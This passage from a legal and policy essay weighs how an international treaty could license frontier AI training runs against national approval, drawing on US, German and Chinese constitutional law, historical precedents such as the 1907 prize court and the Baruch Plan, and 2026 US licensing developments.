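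The sanction works only if states can keep track of the chips. Belfield reported that most assessments had found relatively little smuggling. In December 2026, however, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### Notification

The weakest design requires only a notice. The company tells its national regulator about the planned training run, the regulator informs the treaty body, and the other states may ask questions. The company can start once any waiting period ends, even if the other states are dissatisfied with the answers.

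A legislature would still have to pass a law that requires companies to report and protects their trade secrets. This is a modest step. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers in the United States report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, though President Trump later revoked it. Notification gives other governments time to protest or prepare, but no right to stop the run.

The table lists the main objection that remains under each design. The German column covers the case where the EU has joined the treaty or agreed to Germany's participation.

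| What the treaty body does | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses the company | Delegation to outsiders; Appointments Clause | A transfer, lawful only with a defined programme and a tribunal, and not to foreign states | Needs a special statute; foreign control over a company |
| Decides, and the national regulator must obey | The same two objections | Arguably a transfer, with the same conditions | Needs a statute binding the ministry; foreign control over a company |
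| Can block a national licence by objecting | The same two objections whenever it objects | A transfer, even if it seldom objects | A foreign veto over a company |
| Sets a national ceiling | Delegation, if a lower ceiling becomes law automatically | Later changes must stay within what parliament approved | Little legal objection; China accepted this for ozone |
| Certifies the state | Delegation, if an import ban follows automatically | None to the licence; the EU must adopt trade measures | Political objection to exclusive groups |
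| Receives notice | None to the design itself | None beyond parliament's consent | Rules on sending important data abroad |

The sharpest change comes between the third and fourth rows, where the treaty body stops deciding about companies. In the first three rows, the American objections concern who makes the decision, and better guidance from Congress cannot fully answer them. From the fourth row on, Congress can largely avoid those objections by reserving a choice for an American official. Germany could accept the design in every row if the drafters met its conditions, except that it could not transfer the power to foreign states.

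### Drafting devices and their cost

Drafters who want more than a ceiling or certification can reduce the constitutional objections by changing the details. Most such changes work by letting a national authority depart from the treaty body's view, which also makes the treaty less reliable for the other parties.

Congress could write its own standard into the implementing statute. The American agency would refuse a licence if a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, used a technique that Congress had banned or posed an unreasonable risk to public safety. The treaty body's opinion would be evidence on those points. This standard would answer the objection that Congress gave no guidance, and a company could ask a court whether the agency had followed the law. But the statute and the treaty could come to differ. If the treaty body added a technique to its list of banned ones, the American agency might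 have to finish a public rulemaking before banning it too, and companies could lawfully use it in the meantime.

The statute could also require a US officer to sign each of the treaty body's decisions before it had domestic effect. The officer must be free to withhold the signature, since a compulsory one adds nothing. The statute would then have to say what happens when the treaty body refuses a licence and the officer does not sign. If the refusal lapses, the company can train its model because an official was busy or unwilling to sign. If the refusal still takes effect, the treaty body has decided the case. Other governments would also know that the President could dismiss the officer, so they would see a signature mainly as evidence of what the White House wanted at the time.

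A national override lets the government license a training run that the treaty body has refused. The licence is valid in domestic law but breaches the treaty. In Germany, the arrangement would then probably not count as a transfer of sovereign powers, and in the United States, an American official would still make the final decision. The other states would have to rely on penalties, such as suspending chip exports, to deter a breach.

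Timing is a serious problem for an override. The company could finish its run in about a week on 800 chips, or in a day on 5,600. The 2025 draft gives a state five days to explain itself after a complaint, so the model could exist before other governments had read the explanation. An override would be much more acceptable to those governments if it took effect only after thirty days or more.

Expiry dates limit how long an international decision stays in force. The 2025 draft already sets one for the Director-General's emergency changes. Congress could similarly have the licensing statute expire every five years, so that legislators would have to vote again on the power they had delegated. This would help less in an American court than it would politically, because the statute would still delegate power while it was in force.

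A lapse in a restriction can harm other states even after the restriction returns, because any model a company trained during the lapse stays trained. A company that knew the expiry date could have its chips and data ready.

A tribunal is a partial exception to this pattern. Germany would require something like it before transferring the power, and in the United States it would help with complaints about unfair procedure, though not with the Appointments Clause. Other states would face some delay, and the tribunal might overturn a refusal they considered essential. But national courts would have less reason to reject the treaty body's decisions, which could make the system more reliable.

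These devices work best together. Suppose the American agency licenses the company's run under the statute's own standard and notifies the treaty body, which has thirty days to object with reasons. If it objects, a Senate-confirmed officer has fourteen days to review the file and decide whether to adopt the objection. If the officer adopts it and revokes the licence, the company can sue the agency. If the officer rejects it, the company must wait another thirty days while the governments negotiate.

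Under this arrangement, an objection could delay the company, but only an American decision could stop it. A court would probably accept the delay as a condition that Congress had set. Other states would get access to the evidence, a reasoned answer and more than two months' warning, but no guarantee that the United States would respect their objection.

### Licensing power in the United States in late 2026

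These designs assume that a national agency has the legal power to refuse a training run. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any published Chinese statute appears to create a training licence. The United States has no licensing statute for AI, although its government began to control the release of some models in 2026.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

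Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic. The measure removed both models from public access until 1 July, although the Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By 8 July, the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch. The think tank argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees, calling the system involuntary preapproval.

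They are right about the practical effect, since a developer that has watched the government withdraw a competitor's model will take a request seriously. But this is not the kind of licence a treaty would need. No published law forbids a company to train or release a model without approval, and a company that gets no answer has no clear application to pursue. Export controls are also a poor basis for regulating training, because they cover transfers abroad and to foreigners, while the company in Texas would be using its own chips at home.

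The secrecy of the US framework would also be a problem for other treaty parties. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, an American company might be unable to give a treaty body what the body needs to review a training run.

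Several bills in Congress would give approval a basis in law. On 3 December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, a revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither bill appears to require approval before training, but the government might be able to act before release. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even for use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

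The July version would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If the Secretary supervised that official closely enough, the appointment would satisfy the Constitution, and Congress could later give the official the job of reviewing a treaty body's objections.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into building frontier models. That power could support a treaty ceiling on computation, although most of the measures would not take effect for eighteen months.

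A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to a training licence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set up rules and a review process. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would then need the agency's permission to work on advanced AI. The agency's head would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. That official would therefore decide whether the company's run needed a permit, and the company could ask whether Congress had given enough guidance.

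The Sanders–Casar bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. That policy would not authorise an American agency to obey a treaty body's later decisions, so Congress would have to grant that authority separately.

Any of these laws could face a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it restricted publishing model weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room to regulate models that anyone can download. Vagle (2026) finds it unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* whether weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

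None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

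## How far constitutional law explains the preference for national approval

The treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and civil aviation all leave licences with national regulators, and so do several of the proposals for AI. Constitutional law might be the reason, since national approval avoids legal objections that international approval raises. But governments might prefer it for other reasons and get the legal advantage for free. The causal claim needs four premises:

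1. Major states face real legal obstacles to international approval.
2. Negotiators know about these obstacles and write treaties to avoid them.
3. National approval does avoid them.
4. Nothing else would have led negotiators to the same design.

The third premise is mostly right, as long as the national regulator is free to disagree with the treaty body. The first is only partly right. The American objections are serious, though no court has ruled on them in a comparable case. Germany attaches conditions to delegation, and no Chinese court could enforce a constitutional objection. Whether the other two premises hold depends on what negotiators have done.

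### The prize court and the American Constitution

The clearest case of a treaty that changed because of the US Constitution is the 1907 convention on an International Prize Court, to which President Taft objected. Under the original text, which the US State Department has published, the court would have heard appeals from national prize courts, which ruled on captured ships. It could have ordered the United States to return a ship even after the US Supreme Court had upheld its capture.

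American delegates signed the convention in October 1907, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee delayed it because Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power to the Supreme Court and the lower federal courts, which seemed to rule out an appeal to a foreign court. According to Hansard (1909), the record of the British Parliament, the American delegates at a naval conference in London soon afterwards told other governments that their Constitution precluded such appeals and proposed a way around the problem.

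Governments adopted the solution in September 1910. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1910) refers to "difficulties of a constitutional nature". A state with such difficulties could limit claimants to damages, and the international court could then not declare a capture void or reverse the national court. Every state that joined the convention also had to accept the protocol, and therefore the exception. The Senate consented in February 1911.

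This is strong evidence for the second premise. The treaty states the constitutional reason, and a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu confirms that the United States initiated the change. The objection also seems sincere. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, said in Hansard (1910) that the United States was "most anxious" to establish the court, and he called the problem a technical difficulty. No American court decided whether the objection was correct, but the causal claim requires only that negotiators believed it.

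However, under the protocol an international court would still have judged the capture, though with a weaker remedy. If an AI treaty copied this, an American agency could license a company's training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the treaty body could later make the United States pay for wrongly allowing it, but the licence would stand. Money can compensate a shipowner quite well, but it would do little for a country that feared the finished model.

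The exception also caused resentment. In Hansard (1911), a British member of Parliament complained that the international court would hear appeals from Britain's highest prize court but not from the US Supreme Court. He wanted Britain to be in as good a position as the United States before it ratified. That December the House of Lords rejected the bill Britain needed, largely over fears for its wartime food supply, and the court never opened.

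The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a smaller concession to national constitutions. As Yoo notes, a state that receives a challenge inspection may take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property, though it may not use them to hide a violation. Like the warrants that the Senate insisted on, this clause affects how inspectors enter a plant, but it does not explain why national authorities license the plant.

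### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an international licensing body far more powerful than the one in the 2025 draft agreement. The idea came from consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. Because a reactor can produce material for both electricity and bombs, inspectors of national plants would have to work out what each government intended. If only an international authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, the existence of any other such plant would be a violation.

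President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch's speech to a United Nations commission on 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security and license the rest, including research reactors. National agencies would be subordinate to the Authority as far as its work required. Anyone who ran a dangerous project without its licence would face punishment, which no great power could veto.

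Baruch said the United States would contribute "subject of course to our constitutional processes". He had assured the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would make no agreement without Congress's consent. Both statements concern who must approve a treaty, and in neither did he suggest that the Constitution might forbid its terms.

Congress even prepared for an international agreement in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August and which created a national commission to license the use of atomic energy. Under section 8, the Act and the commission's actions give way to any conflicting provisions of a later treaty approved by the Senate or a later agreement approved by Congress. Legislators who thought international control unconstitutional would have had little reason to provide for it. However, section 8 refers to the "provisions" of an agreement,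 and a court that reasoned as the D.C. Circuit did about methyl bromide might not have counted the international authority's later decisions among them.

The plan failed for other reasons. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes a dispute over which side would make concessions first. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months, followed by a system of control. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the loss of the veto and called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He also considered the proposed inspections incompatible with sovereignty.

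In December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test. More American flexibility might not have saved them. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

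The negotiators paid some attention to domestic law. Wu reports that the UN commission's second report, in 1947, included procedures for national courts to issue search warrants when there was probable cause to suspect a secret plant. These procedures resemble the Fourth Amendment's rule on searches, but they did not affect the authority's licensing power.

The Baruch Plan is good evidence that an American government can propose international approval without treating the Constitution as a bar. It is weaker evidence that the Constitution would not have mattered later, because no treaty reached the Senate, where the objection to the prize court had come up months after the delegates signed. The Supreme Court had also not yet decided the modern appointments cases, so a negotiator today would hear more warnings from government lawyers than Baruch did.

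### Two European bodies that decide applications

If constitutional obstacles were the main reason for national approval, international approval should be common where those obstacles are low, and Europe offers a partial test of this.

The European Patent Office examines inventions for the EU's members and other countries, including Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. A patent it grants has the effect of a national patent in each country the applicant has chosen. Article 24(1) of Germany's constitution let the country join by ordinary statute, and the Dutch constitution has a similar clause. The office's design also made the transfer of power easier to accept, because the founding convention sets out the tests an invention must pass, provides for internal appeals, and lets national courts revoke a European patent for their own territory.

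But a company would need a licence to train AI, whereas it does not need a patent to use its own invention. The Patent Office does exercise power over competitors, who must respect the patents it grants. If it refuses a patent, however, the applicant may still use the invention, provided this does not infringe somebody else's patent, and can usually apply to national offices instead.

The EU's licensing of medicines is a closer match. Since 1995, companies have needed a central authorisation to sell certain new medicines in the EU, including those made by biotechnology. Experts from national regulators meet at the European Medicines Agency to assess the evidence and give an opinion. The European Commission then decides after consulting representatives of the member states, and without its approval the medicine cannot lawfully be sold anywhere in the EU.

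This was constitutionally possible because the member states had already transferred power over their common market to institutions with an elected parliament and a court where companies can challenge refusals. In 1958, the European Court of Justice held in *Meroni* that the institutions could not hand wide discretion to bodies outside the treaties, which is one reason the Commission decides and the agency advises. The ruling affected which European body decides, but it did not return the decision to national regulators.

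The history of the European medicines system suggests that legal power was not enough to bring about central approval. From the 1970s, a European committee gave non-binding opinions on medicines, and national regulators routinely objected to each other's approvals. Governments accepted binding central decisions only after about twenty years. Each country still authorises clinical trials on its own territory, although countries now assess many applications together. Clinical trials are more like AI training than sales are, because trials and training both happen before a product reaches the public.

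Nuclear energy is an even better comparison. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear community, gives it formal ownership of the special fissile material in its members' civilian plants. Member governments accepted this but kept reactor licensing for themselves. Their constitutions allowed them to transfer considerable powers to European institutions, so constitutional law is unlikely to explain why they kept licensing.

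### Industry, secrecy, distrust and enforcement

Industry changed the American proposal in 1946 about as visibly as the Constitution had changed the prize court. Lilienthal's group wanted the international authority to take over uranium and thorium mining. Wu reports that mining interests sought out Baruch to argue against the takeover. One executive warned that international managers would upset wages and have trouble running a workforce of many nationalities. John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's team, objected that international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise, which is close to a constitutional argument. He also made an economic argument that countries would not surrender mines that produced uranium as a by-product of something more important to them. The team replaced ownership with the vaguer word "dominion", and the UN commission's first report made ownership of mines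 optional.

Secrecy was another reason to keep control at home. The 1946 Act, which allowed for a treaty, also prohibited sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. A licensing body for AI would also need extensive information, since the 2025 draft calls for all of a company's code and training data. But secrecy is only part of the explanation, because many governments that refuse to share licensing decisions admit international inspectors, who also learn secrets.

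Distrust explains more of the preference for national approval than constitutional law does. According to a contemporary account in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky argued that an international control body could "very easily paralyse the development of many countries". An American or Chinese official might fear something similar today. An inspector can embarrass a government, but someone who decides applications can hold back its companies for years while appearing to follow the rules. Finke makes a related point about AI treaties that would hold under any constitution. States' views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and a state with too little room to act on a new assessment is more likely to break the agreement.

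The need for local enforcement is a weaker explanation than it seems. National officials would have to stop an unlawful training run, but they could do this whether a national or an international body made the licensing decision. In the EU, for example, national authorities keep unapproved medicines off the market based on the Commission's decisions.

Disarmament proposals from 1962 help separate these explanations from the constitutional one. In *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law*, Partan (1965) compared American and Soviet drafts of a treaty on complete disarmament. Both relied on each country's own laws, rather than direct international control, to govern individuals. American negotiators may have had the Constitution in mind, but the Soviet government chose the same arrangement even though it had no independent court that could strike down a treaty.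 A wish to keep control at home explains both drafts.

The fourth premise therefore fails. Constitutional law explains some features of treaties, such as awarding damages instead of reversing a decision, or requiring a warrant before a search. It explains much less about why governments so widely keep licensing for themselves. The American objections still matter. If the United States and China came to trust a treaty body enough to let it license training, political resistance would no longer hide the legal problems, and a company that was refused a license would have good reason to raise them.

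### Changing the law or accepting the risk

One could even argue that constitutional law explains almost none of the preference for national approval, because a government that really wants an agreement can amend its constitution. France's Constitutional Council ruled in January 1999 that France could not ratify the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court without a constitutional amendment. Parliament passed one that summer, and France ratified the treaty the following year. Germany amended its Basic Law in 2000 so that it could surrender its own citizens to the court.

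Partan gave the United States similar advice. He concluded that the Constitution quite possibly allowed a disarmament agreement under which an outside authority regulated Americans, but he recommended amending the Constitution in several respects to remove the doubt. He also suggested that a treaty could provide for constitutional changes in countries whose legal systems made enforcement unreliable.

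An American amendment is much harder to pass than a French or German one, since it normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. In the early 1950s, Senator John Bricker instead led a campaign for an amendment to limit the treaty power. An early version would have barred treaties that let an international organisation control matters essentially within American domestic jurisdiction. A milder version later fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate. Bricker's proposal suggests that its supporters did not trust the existing Constitution to prevent such treaties, but it also shows how strongly many senators disliked them.

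A government could instead sign and accept the legal risk, as the United States has done with the binational trade panels.

The main reply is that other countries would bear much of this risk. The US Supreme Court does not give advisory opinions, so it could not approve an AI treaty in advance, whereas Germany's Constitutional Court can at least rule on an act of approval before ratification. In the United States, a ruling might come only after the treaty body had refused a company a license and the company had sued. Suppose China has stopped several of its own companies from training models, and a judge in Texas then suspends the body's refusal to license an American run. The company could finish its run well before an appeals court was likely to decide the case, and China could not undo that run by resuming its own projects.

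This gives China a reason to prefer an American licence with a secure legal basis, even if an American official issues it. But national enforcement, as Partan warned, may restrain only conduct that the government already wants to restrain. An administration that lost interest in the treaty could appoint a lenient regulator and license the training run without needing a court ruling.

Partan answered in part that the branches of a government can disagree, and that one may hold the others to the treaty. If Congress put the treaty's limits into a statute and let outsiders sue over unlawful licences, a court could cancel a licence that the President wanted a company to have. Independent courts, which make international approval risky in the United States, would then make its national licences more credible. China could not offer the same assurance, so American negotiators would probably ask it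 for more inspections in return.
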